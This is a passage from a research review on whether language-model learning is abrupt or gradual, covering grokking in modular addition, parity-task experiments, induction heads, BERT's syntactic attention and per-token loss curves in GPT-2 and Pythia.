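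One remedy is to align the curves at their onsets before averaging, but this can create false jumps. With 150 checkpoints and random noise, the largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints will typically be more than three times the standard deviation of the noise, even if the model has learned nothing. Aligning many such curves at their largest rises and averaging them produces a sharp rise at that point. Researchers can reduce this risk by locating the rise with the odd-numbered checkpoints and measuring it with the even-numbered ones.

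### What a fair estimate needs

To estimate what share of learning is abrupt, researchers have to state in advance how quickly a change must happen to count. The formula for dating breakthroughs, which Kangaslahti and colleagues also used, doesn't set this threshold. A criterion could require, for example, that 80% of the improvement happen within 1% of the training run. Getting ten checkpoints within that interval takes about 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints across the run, several times as many as Pythia has. With fewer, researchers can often say only that a change took less time than the gap between checkpoints.

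Researchers also need to choose tasks or tokens without regard to how sharp their curves are. Suppose that a tenth of all abilities arrive abruptly, and that researchers notice 90% of these but only 10% of the gradual ones. Half of the abilities in the literature will then be abrupt. Searching through many curves makes this bias worse. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, with about 40 scoring rules per task and results from about ten model families, which gives about 88,000 combinations. If one in a thousand looked sharp by chance, the search would turn up about 88 apparent breakthroughs. By contrast, a random sample of 400 independent tasks would estimate a true share of 10% to within about three percentage points 95% of the time.

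A good fit to a step-shaped curve means little until researchers have fitted a gradual curve to the same data. This applies to the S-shaped curves that Wang fitted to the losses on individual tokens, and to any other family of curves flexible enough to follow a slow decline. The comparison has to penalise extra parameters or test both curves on checkpoints not used in the fitting. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, made such a comparison for people practising cognitive tasks. They fitted 25,280 individual learning curves, each with 500 measurements, and found that several power laws joined end to end explained them significantly better than a single one, even after controlling for complexity. Where one power law gave way to the next, people typically did slightly worse and then surpassed their earlier performance. The individual curves thus showed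 gradual improvement interrupted by breaks, and a study of language models should allow for the same possibility.

Finally, researchers should repeat the training with different seeds and measure the width of the change in each run before averaging the results. A few runs may not be enough. If half of all runs acquire an ability, three runs will all give the same result a quarter of the time, making the ability look either reliable or absent. With ten runs, that happens about one time in 500.

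## Experiments on designed tasks whose solution is known

Researchers who examine a language model usually have no known answer against which to check a conclusion, such as that a mechanism formed at step 40,000. Designed tasks partly solve this problem, because the researchers who write a task know exactly what function the network has to compute and how often each part of it comes up in training. If there are few possible inputs, they can also test the network on every one. This makes it possible to disprove a claim about what the network has learned or when it learned it.

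But a network can often compute the same function in more than one way, so knowing the function doesn't reveal the mechanism. Researchers have spent years studying networks that do modular addition and were still correcting one another about the mechanism in 2025.

### Grokking

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after nine is two. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, to fill in missing entries in tables of modular arithmetic and similar operations. Each number was given to the network as a symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. In their main example, division modulo 97, they trained on half the table. The network got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving the other half until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect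 on it only near step 1,000,000. They called this late generalization grokking.

In this example, the climb may have taken up most of the million steps. It looks steep mainly because the original chart has a logarithmic time axis, though later papers usually describe grokking as sudden. The long delay is more striking, and it depended heavily on the amount of data. In a related task with about 25–30% of the table available for training, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on the two parts of the table rose at closer to the same time.

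Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network gets its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They found that the network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their angles. To add $a$ and $b$, it gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

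$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where the sum runs over only five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the network they studied most closely) and $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. One frequency alone would barely be enough, because the best wrong answer would score 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

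This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else from the scores cut its loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, so they could check how much of it was present earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change before the visible ability does. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the five frequencies kept in its output. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs with only those five frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

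| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network built its general method over about 8,000 epochs, while its test loss hardly changed. The loss dropped only during cleanup, when weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks all the weights, removed the memorized answers that had been interfering. So the mechanism developed gradually in one of the best-known examples of abrupt learning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no way to predict when the drop would happen, and both measures require the frequencies of the finished network.

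### What later work confirmed and revised

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found the circles, and calls them a robust regularity. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how they arise in a simple two-layer network. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the two layers tends to win. Each neuron's answer is noisy, but most of the noise cancels when the network adds up many of them. The paper also divides grokking into three stages, but these differ from the earlier ones. Test loss already dropped sharply in the second stage, while the weights were still growing, and in the third stage weight decay slowly brought accuracy close to perfect.

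Researchers have revised their account of how the network combines the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues thought that it added the two angles, a method later called the Clock. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that some networks instead averaged the two points on the circle, a method they called the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) concluded that both were versions of a single, more general algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then re-examined a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. The network's first layer of neurons had almost exactly the same geometry as the Pizza's, and the paper concluded that the Clock as originally described doesn't arise in practice.

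*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) made the broader claim that networks use the same general method for a whole family of operations, including reordering a list. As McCracken and colleagues recount, another team later analyzed networks trained on reordering under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. The progress measures also don't transfer easily between operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure tracked grokking well for modular addition, but multiplication needed a different one.

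The delay depends on details of the setup. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularization. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues traced many such failures to grok to rounding errors. Once a network has memorized its training data, it can keep lowering its loss just by becoming more confident. When the right answer outweighs all the others by more than about eight million to one, standard computer arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, and much of the training signal disappears. Preventing this error allowed networks to grok without weight decay, even though their weights grew. Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay, either by changing the training algorithm or by representing each number more compactly. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had already produced grokking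 on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data.

The change can be sharp without the delay. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the gap between training and test loss vanished, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training. Language models typically see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorize it before generalizing. The sharp fall in both losses is therefore probably a better guide than the delay to how they might learn.

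### Sixty-four puzzles under one smooth curve

Nanda and colleagues studied a single ability. Minniti and colleagues built a task with many abilities of known frequency, called hierarchical sparse parity, to find out whether many abrupt changes can underlie a smooth curve, and partly to test ideas from the quantization model. The network receives a string of random bits and a label that identifies which puzzle to solve. In the simplest puzzles, it must determine whether an odd number of certain bits are 1, without being told which bits matter. Harder puzzles combine this kind of answer with the answer to another puzzle.

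In a parity task, a network that uses only some of the relevant bits does no better than guessing. If the answer depends on two bits and the network uses only one, it will be right half the time. The design of the task therefore makes an abrupt change in accuracy likely.

In the simplest version there were 64 separate puzzles, each depending on two of 32 bits, with another 32 bits as distractors. The most common puzzle came up 64 times as often as the rarest. The network learned all of them within about 13,700 steps. The loss on each puzzle dropped abruptly at its own time, but the weighted average of the losses fell smoothly, over a span 22.6 times as broad as the median for a single puzzle.

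That figure depends mostly on how spread out the onsets were, which Minniti and colleagues influenced when they chose the frequencies. It therefore isn't an estimate of how much averaging hides in a language model.

The network tended to learn the more frequent puzzles first. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean the network always learned a more frequent puzzle earlier. The correlation was weaker in all four repeats, at −0.77 and −0.71 with new starting weights and −0.71 and −0.63 with the frequencies reassigned. In a separate hierarchy of 60 puzzles, a puzzle ten times rarer took about 9.6 times as long to learn, compared with about twice as long in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, which also used parity. So even for tasks with known solutions, there is no general rule for how much longer rare skills take to learn.

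Minniti and colleagues also tested whether a network would learn a two-part ability in two steps. Each of 32 composed puzzles combined one bit of its own with a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other puzzles. The answer was 0 if both parts were 1, and otherwise 1. A network that has learned only one part can determine the answer when that part is 0, but when it is 1, both answers are equally likely. Its best possible loss is therefore half a bit, compared with 0.81 bits when it has learned neither part and zero when it has learned both. In the example they highlighted, the network learned the puzzle's own part by about step 750 and the shared part by about step 12,550. In between, its loss stayed close to the predicted half bit.

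This result comes from a single run, and Minniti and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove the network computes the two parts separately. Another of their experiments suggests the caution is justified. They trained networks on pairs of puzzles in which the answer to one (the child) depended on the answer to the other (the parent). When the child puzzles were only 10% more frequent than their parents, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 cases. When the child puzzles were five times as frequent, the networks learned the child first in 73 of 96 cases, and many had apparently found a direct route to the answer that skipped the parent. So even when researchers write the function themselves, what counts as a single unit depends on the training data as well as the function.

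The experiments also tested whether the steps add up to a power law. When network size varied, the exponents came within 6% of the predicted values. When the amount of data varied, they were off by 10–27%. They were also 43–73% lower in the second half of the fitted range than in the first, so the steps didn't produce a stable power law in this case.

### Recovering units from a network that names numbers

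Minniti and colleagues tried to discover the parts of a task, which the researchers in the parity experiments had known beforehand. They trained a small transformer to turn digits into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six", using only 300 numbers of up to six digits. At many points in training, they estimated how much the next update would improve the network's prediction of each word. They then looked for groups of predictions that improved together and treated each group as the work of one unit.

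They found 13 candidate units. Three developed almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the others developed between about steps 250 and 1,500 of a 5,000-step run. From these units they built a smaller model, which made the same prediction as the original 84.7% of the time but got only 45.7% of complete names right, compared with 70.3% for the original. Some components of the units had clear meanings, such as whether a group of three digits contains a hundreds digit. A simple description of this kind fitted 23 of the 39 components well on new examples.

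These results are weak evidence that the network learned in discrete units. The method requires every unit to be either on or off for a given prediction, so it will find on-off units whether or not the network uses them. On new data, the units explained 45–53% of the variation in the estimated effects of training, while the same number of less restricted components explained 75–79%. The correlation of 0.99 that Minniti and colleagues report between the units' average curve and the network's improvement is also weak evidence, because two curves that rise and level off at about the same time will usually be strongly correlated.

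The known solution was more useful for finding what the network lacked. No recovered component handled zeros cleanly, and the network made many of its worst errors on numbers such as 3002. Minniti and colleagues wrote a short program that names numbers correctly, trained a model to follow its steps, and used that model to guide a larger transformer. The transformer's accuracy on numbers with zeros between other digits rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. They haven't yet reported a control with scrambled guidance, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training signal rather than the content of the program.

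### From designed tasks to text

Like the proof by Ren and colleagues, the parity experiments show that a smooth curve can conceal abrupt changes, but not that this happens in language models. The puzzles produce abrupt changes largely because they give no partial credit, and text gives partial credit almost everywhere. A model completing "The capital of Australia is" can improve by learning that a place name should follow, then that it should be Australian, and then that Canberra is more likely than Sydney. Each of these may itself be learned gradually. The skills that a sentence requires are also unlabelled and overlapping, unlike the puzzles, which were labelled and clearly separated.

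Minniti and colleagues say they haven't tested their framework on natural language, and that it's unclear how far it extends to complex skills that "may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines". Liu and colleagues assumed for simplicity that skills contribute independently to the loss, which they likewise say is perhaps "not fully realistic".

### Using transitions as an answer key

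Designed tasks are more useful for checking methods, because there is little reason to trust a method on problems with unknown answers if it fails on tasks whose answers are known. Researchers who want to find hidden breakthroughs in text could first test whether their method recovers the 64 learning times from the parity network without seeing which puzzle each example belongs to. Kangaslahti and colleagues similarly tested POLCA, their method for splitting up a model's loss, on arithmetic, and Baherwani and colleagues designed synthetic attention tasks alongside their work on language models.

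Such a test also needs abilities that the network learns gradually. If every ability is abrupt, a method that reports a breakthrough everywhere will get a perfect score. The single-layer network that Saxe and colleagues analysed could serve as a control, since it improves without a plateau. Researchers could also mix parity tasks with puzzles that reward partial solutions and count how often the method misclassifies one kind as the other.

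Grokking also shows why transitions need to be dated carefully. If a method correctly detected the general mechanism in Nanda and colleagues' network at epoch 5,000, it would be judged wrong by more than 4,000 epochs if the drop in test loss were the answer key. Sudden transitions in language models have the same problem because researchers usually date them by the model's behaviour. Such a date is a reliable answer key for when a mechanism formed only if an examination of the mechanism itself, like the one Nanda and colleagues did, shows that it changed at the same time as the behaviour.

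## Sudden changes traced to mechanisms inside language models

In a few cases, researchers have examined both a language model's behaviour and the mechanism behind it during a sudden change. In some, they also altered the model or its training to test whether the mechanism caused the behaviour. Nearly all of this work concerns attention heads.

### Induction heads

Suppose a model is given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word. An induction head makes "sat" more likely because "sat" followed "cat" earlier in the text. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each word to the position of the word after it. The position of "sat" then carries the information that the word before it was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head uses this information to locate "sat" and raise its probability.

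These two heads work for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in the training text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues therefore looked for them by showing models a random sequence of tokens twice (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). Memorized statistics don't help predict the second copy, so a head that attends to the token that came next in the first copy and raises its probability must be using the context.

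Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage and its loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference grew abruptly while induction heads were forming and the loss showed its small bump, then stayed constant. One-layer models showed no such change, as expected if an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

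*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also reports a more direct test. The researchers changed the architecture so that each position automatically carried some information about the token before it, which a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the need for two heads to work together causes at least part of the delay, although the new architecture may have helped in other ways too.

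Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They considered the evidence strong for small models made only of attention layers, but mainly correlational for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed the ability to learn a task from a few examples to a different set of heads. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at two positions in a passage, which doesn't show how much of the total fall in loss the heads account for. Nobody appears to have measured that in a large model.

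### What sets the timing and the steepness

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of nature. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models while varying the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences in each training step) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). They tracked how strongly a model's best head attended to the right token in a repeated random sequence. This score began to climb after about

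$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

steps. Model size made no significant difference, even when they included Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights.

For batches of 16 sequences of 128 tokens, the formula gives an onset near step 10,200, after 21 million tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives an onset at about step 390, after 820 million tokens. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the window began after about three times as many tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before the onset by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%.

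Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This slightly overstates how good the prediction is, because the number of tokens is by definition the number of steps times $B$ times $C$, so it would follow $B$ and $C$ closely even if every run needed the same number of steps. The result still seems stable, since six combinations of batch and context size gave similar onsets with each of three seeds.

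The formation of induction heads is the best-known sudden change in language models, and its steepness depends partly on how repetitive the training text is. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. With fewer repetitions, the onset hardly moved, but the score climbed more slowly and ended lower. At the lowest level they tried, no induction heads formed.

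The kind of repetition in the text also matters. In another experiment, they trained models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed when tokens recurred at 10% of positions and the same token followed 90% of the time. They didn't form when these two figures were swapped, although both texts contained equally many repeated pairs.

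### Five stages in a very small model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) report numbers that can be used to estimate how much induction heads affect the loss, at least in a tiny model. They trained a language model with about 3 million weights, two layers of attention heads and none of the other layers that transformers normally have. They divided its training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the model to perform as well as it does.

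If a model has only two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with a loss below some small number $\epsilon$ form a disc with an area proportional to $\epsilon$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the other weight doesn't matter, and the settings form a strip whose area, within a fixed neighbourhood, is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. More generally, the volume of settings that come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss nearby shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. A lower coefficient means more ways to change the weights without harming the predictions, so researchers often read it as a sign of a simpler solution.

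Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient for a real network by moving the weights randomly around their values at a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rose. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training hasn't reached, but the estimates were stable. They drew a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in behaviour and in the attention heads that coincided with each stage. The shares below are calculated from their figures.

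| Stage | Steps | What the model learned | Change in coefficient | Fall in loss | Share of steps | Share of fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | +26.4 | 2.33 | 2% | 52% |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common longer phrases, use of position | +22.5 | 1.22 | 11% | 27% |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | −1.6 | 0.18 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | +8.6 | 0.40 | 17% | 9% |
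| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | +1.8 | 0.34 | 66% | 8% |

The induction circuit formed during stages 3 and 4, which account for 13% of the fall in loss. The circuit's share is probably smaller, because the model would have been learning other things during those 10,500 steps.

Any of the boundaries would be hard to find from the loss. The loss falls by an average of 2.6 per 1,000 steps in stage 1, then by 0.22, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01 in the later stages, which looks like ordinary slowing down. These averages could hide a small bump within a stage, but progress doesn't look unusually fast in the stages when the two parts of the induction circuit form.

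Hoogland and colleagues trained a second network to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input, and it provides a clearer case of change with little effect on the loss. In two consecutive stages, the network became more specialised to the kind of problem in its training data. These stages took up more than half of the run but produced less than 5% of the fall in loss, while the coefficient dropped substantially.

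The change was less abrupt than the word "stage" suggests. The two induction stages took up 21% of the language model's training, far too long to count as sudden if the criterion is, for example, 80% of the improvement within 1% of the run. Earlier work had found rapid transitions in very small networks, and Hoogland and colleagues expected that changes in larger models such as theirs might be more gradual. They described the link between the coefficient and the model's development as suggestive, since it rests on changes that happen at the same time. They found nothing significant to report about the last two thirds of training, although the loss fell almost as much there as in stage 4.

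### Grammar in BERT

BERT's sudden drop in loss offers better evidence about cause, because Chen and colleagues intervened during training. They studied syntactic attention structure, in which individual attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, for example by linking "ugly" to "nests". They measured it by taking the best head for each relation and counting how often its strongest link was grammatically correct.

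This score rose almost entirely within a brief window, then levelled off while the loss kept dropping steeply. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "These patients do respect themselves" from "These patients do respect himself". Both changes happened within the 20,000–30,000 steps of the drop in loss. Both stayed sharp when Chen and colleagues used continuous scores, and when they measured training progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps.

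Among 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, those with more attention structure linking grammatically related words had no better loss or grammar scores. This comparison of finished models would have suggested that the structure was unimportant, so Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that either penalised or rewarded such attention. The results are averages over three seeds. The grammar score is the percentage of sentence pairs judged correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

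| Attention structure | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

When they suppressed the structure throughout training, neither sudden change clearly appeared, and the models did worse on grammar. They also shifted the time at which the structure formed, and the improvement in grammar still came after it. These results make a fairly strong case that the internal change leads to the behavioural one. The models must also have some other way of learning grammar, since the suppressed ones still did better than chance. Promoting the structure raised the loss a lot without clearly improving grammar.

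Briefly suppressing the structure with a penalty made it form sooner and more strongly, though the advantage in loss had disappeared by step 300,000. Under longer suppression, the models began to improve in a different way at around step 6,000, apparently by relying more on distant words. If Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty after that, the structure never appeared abruptly. Lifting it while the models were still developing this alternative led to the worst performance.

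Chen and colleagues don't report how much of the total fall in loss the structure accounts for, but their results allow a crude estimate of how much worse a model does without it. Guessing uniformly among BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.3, so ordinary training reduced the loss by about 8.8 by step 300,000. The suppressed models' loss ended up 0.21 higher, which is about 2% of that reduction. The structure may contribute more than this to an ordinary run, because the suppressed models had found a partial substitute, or less, because the penalty itself may have harmed them.

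The loss curve may also have concealed sudden transitions in the suppressed models. Their ability to use context improved in a series of abrupt steps, starting with the longest contexts and moving to shorter ones, while their loss declined smoothly. In ordinary training, all context lengths seemed to improve at once, but the checkpoints were further apart by then, so similar steps could have gone unnoticed. Chen and colleagues concede that these sudden changes might disappear with a better architecture and better training settings.

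### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause of sudden changes by altering a model after training. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size, and four tasks:

- copying, in which the model repeats a string of numbers
- in-context repetition, in which it completes a word such as "attention" after seeing it earlier
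- pattern completion, in which it continues a numbered list
- indirect object identification, in which it works out that John must be giving something to Mary, and not to himself

On the copying task, models of the same size that differed only in their seed succeeded at very different times, and larger models tended to succeed earlier. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million succeeded by the end of training, but some smaller ones never did. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article that accompanies the paper, the probability of the right token jumped at the onset from near zero to about 0.6 in one of the largest models.

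To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved a prompt with the checkpoint just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern, which specifies how much each position draws on every earlier position. Then they ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, substituting the later pattern in one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. Substituting the patterns of up to 16 top heads at once recovered most of the missing performance, although everything else in the model still came from the earlier checkpoint. On the copying task, two of the most important heads matched those in the induction circuit, with one having learned a previous-token pattern and the other a copying pattern.

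So the earlier model could already do most of the task once its heads attended to the right places. It is less clear what had changed in the model. A head's attention pattern depends on the output of every earlier layer, so a transplanted pattern can reflect changes elsewhere in the later model. The researchers also picked the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to test them, which tends to exaggerate the result. And the patterns could have developed steadily between the checkpoints.

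It is also unclear how much these abilities contribute to the total loss, but their effect can't be very noticeable. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* notes that Pythia models of the same size had similar training losses even though their abilities differed greatly between seeds.

### Removing the plateau

Text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed tasks that have one. In one task, each of 16 output bits depends on whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. For each output bit, the model has to find the right three of the 16 input bits, out of 560 possible combinations. The model learned the output bits one after another, and its loss stayed flat for long stretches between drops. In the drop they examined most closely, two attention heads went between steps 2,500 and 3,000 from attending almost evenly to attending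 to the right bits.

The researchers then raised every head's attention to the right positions, a method they adapted from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025). The plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. A harder version of the task had eight relevant bits, which could be chosen in 12,870 ways. On this version, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the added attention, but converged in under 1,000 steps with it.

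Like other parity puzzles, these tasks give no partial credit, so sudden drops were to be expected. The other designed task is more informative. The model sees successive rows of coloured cells and must predict the next row, in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it stayed flat for longer before dropping, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pointed the heads to the right cells, the flat stretch lasted only about 100 steps at every length. Short and long rows follow the same kind of rule, so whether a model learns a task gradually or suddenly can depend on how hard it is to find the relevant positions.

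If training is a kind of search, that would explain both the scattered onsets and the advantage of larger models. Each head would be another chance to find the right pattern, and models did better with more heads on both designed tasks. Models can also still be learning during a plateau. Gopalani and Hu found that small transformers often develop an interpretable partial solution during this period, while their outputs become repetitive and their internal representations of different tokens become nearly identical.

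Baherwani and colleagues caution that the patterns in their designed tasks depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in every text. Their Pythia models also had fewer than a billion weights, and the abilities they tested were basic.

### Chosen prompts and visible patterns

Each onset in the Pythia experiments is for a single prompt, because onsets differ even between prompts for the same task. Using several prompts at once would have made it harder to identify the heads involved or to compare model sizes. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model may learn all at once how to copy, but learn when to copy at different times for different prompts.

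They checked whether different copying prompts at least relied on the same heads in seven of the largest models. On average, two prompts shared about six of their top 16 heads. That is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the heads still differed. In one model, the prompts shared only two heads, barely more than chance.

A model can also succeed on a prompt long after it develops the mechanism that seems to explain that success. Baherwani and colleagues trained new models with 160 million weights using Pythia's settings. For these settings, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads form by about step 390. The models learned in-context repetition, but none solved the copying prompt within 5,000 steps. If the formula holds for these models, the scattered times at which copying began in Pythia can't simply be the times when induction heads formed.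 This would also explain why copying starts at different times in different runs even though induction heads appear at similar times.

The focus on attention is another reason for caution, because attention patterns are unusually easy to inspect. Each one is a grid of numbers showing which positions a head draws on. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* instead follows an internal representation of how many characters a line contains, which models use to predict line breaks. Removing this representation had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as it formed. Smaller starting weights slowed the transition, which fits the theory of interdependent parts if they mainly lengthened the wait before the rise rather than the rise itself.

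The choice of prompts may also favour sudden onsets. In three of Baherwani and colleagues' four tasks, the right token already appears in the prompt, so a model whose attention heads attend to the right place has nearly solved the problem. To name the capital of Australia, by contrast, a model has to get the answer from its weights, and a better attention pattern can't supply it if training hasn't yet stored it there.

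## Loss curves of individual tokens during pretraining

Researchers who study mechanisms usually choose an ability to examine, often because it appears suddenly. To avoid this selection, they can sample tokens at random from ordinary text and track a model's loss on each one.

### How to make a curve

Researchers pick a random position in text held out of training. They give each checkpoint the text up to that position and record the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. These probabilities give a per-token loss curve. The same word has a different curve in another sentence. For example, "Canberra" is much easier to predict after "the capital of Australia is" than after "she moved to".

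Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) plotted loss curves for a million individual tokens in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters five times, changing the starting weights and the order of the data. Each run lasted a million steps and covered 33 billion tokens, or about six passes through the training text. They drew 100,000 sequences from held-out text, picked ten tokens from each, and tested every run on these tokens at 222 checkpoints.

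Tokens were sampled regardless of the shape of their loss curves, which removes the selection problem. A million tokens are also plenty. Even if the ten tokens from each sequence were no more informative than one, an estimated share of 10% would be accurate to about 0.2 percentage points. But a random sample of tokens gives more weight to abilities that matter for more tokens. The sample contains many commas, while an ability that matters for one token in 100,000 would affect only about ten tokens in the million.

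The spacing of the checkpoints also limits what the curves can show. Chang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at the start and every 25,000 at the end, so for most of the run the gap was about 2.5% of the steps completed so far. This works well on a logarithmic time axis, but on a linear axis the checkpoints get sparser as training goes on. An interval of 1% of the run contains ten checkpoints only in roughly the first 36,000 steps, and after about step 400,000 the gap between two checkpoints is longer than the interval.

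### What a million curves look like

Chang and colleagues measured loss in bits, also called surprisal. One bit corresponds to a halving of the probability, and guessing uniformly among the model's 50,000 tokens gives about 15.6 bits. They fitted a smoothed line of 25 segments to each curve, with time on a logarithmic axis, and summarised each curve with several measures:

- Final surprisal is the average over the last quarter of training.
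- Variability is the standard deviation over the last quarter.
- Age of acquisition is the logarithm of the step at which the fitted line first gets halfway from chance to its lowest point.
- Forgettability is the sum of all the rises along the fitted line.

The table gives each measure's correlation between runs and the share of its variation across tokens explained by simple features of the text. These features include how common the token is, how likely it is after the previous four tokens, and its part of speech.

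| Measure | Correlation between runs | Explained by token frequency alone | Explained by all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 0.98 | 27% | 61% |
| Variability | 0.65 | 25% | 32% |
| Age of acquisition | 0.84 | 76% | 78% |
| Forgettability | 0.79 | 8% | 27% |

Although the aggregate loss declined smoothly, the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and many of these changes recurred across runs. For example, the loss on the token "lane" in an advertisement that had already used the product name "fastlane" had similar peaks and dips in all five runs. The median token's loss curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

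The runs saw the data in different orders, so a particular batch of text can't explain a change that recurs in all of them. The mix of text also stayed the same throughout training. Chang and colleagues concluded that the model must reach a certain state before it can make some of these changes, which suggests that some abilities depend on others learned earlier. The inference is reasonable, but the 99.93% figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because it is based on the distance between whole curves. Two curves can match well because they start and end at similar levels, even if their sudden changes happen at somewhat different times. The figure also means that around 700 of the million tokens had a closer curve.

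Chang and colleagues don't report what share of the curves were abrupt, and their fitted lines would be a poor basis for estimating it. If the segments are evenly spaced on a log scale from step 100 to step 1,000,000, each one covers a 45% increase in the number of steps, so a change that looked sudden around step 100,000 could have taken tens of thousands of steps.

A token's surprisal can also rise suddenly. Among 269 tokens that were highly forgettable but ended with very low surprisal, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits from which the model later recovered. A rise of that size cuts the token's probability to less than a fifth of what it was. Chang and colleagues call this forgetting, but they note that the model may be improving overall. If it learns that several different words can follow a phrase, it has to lower the probability of the one that came next in the sample.

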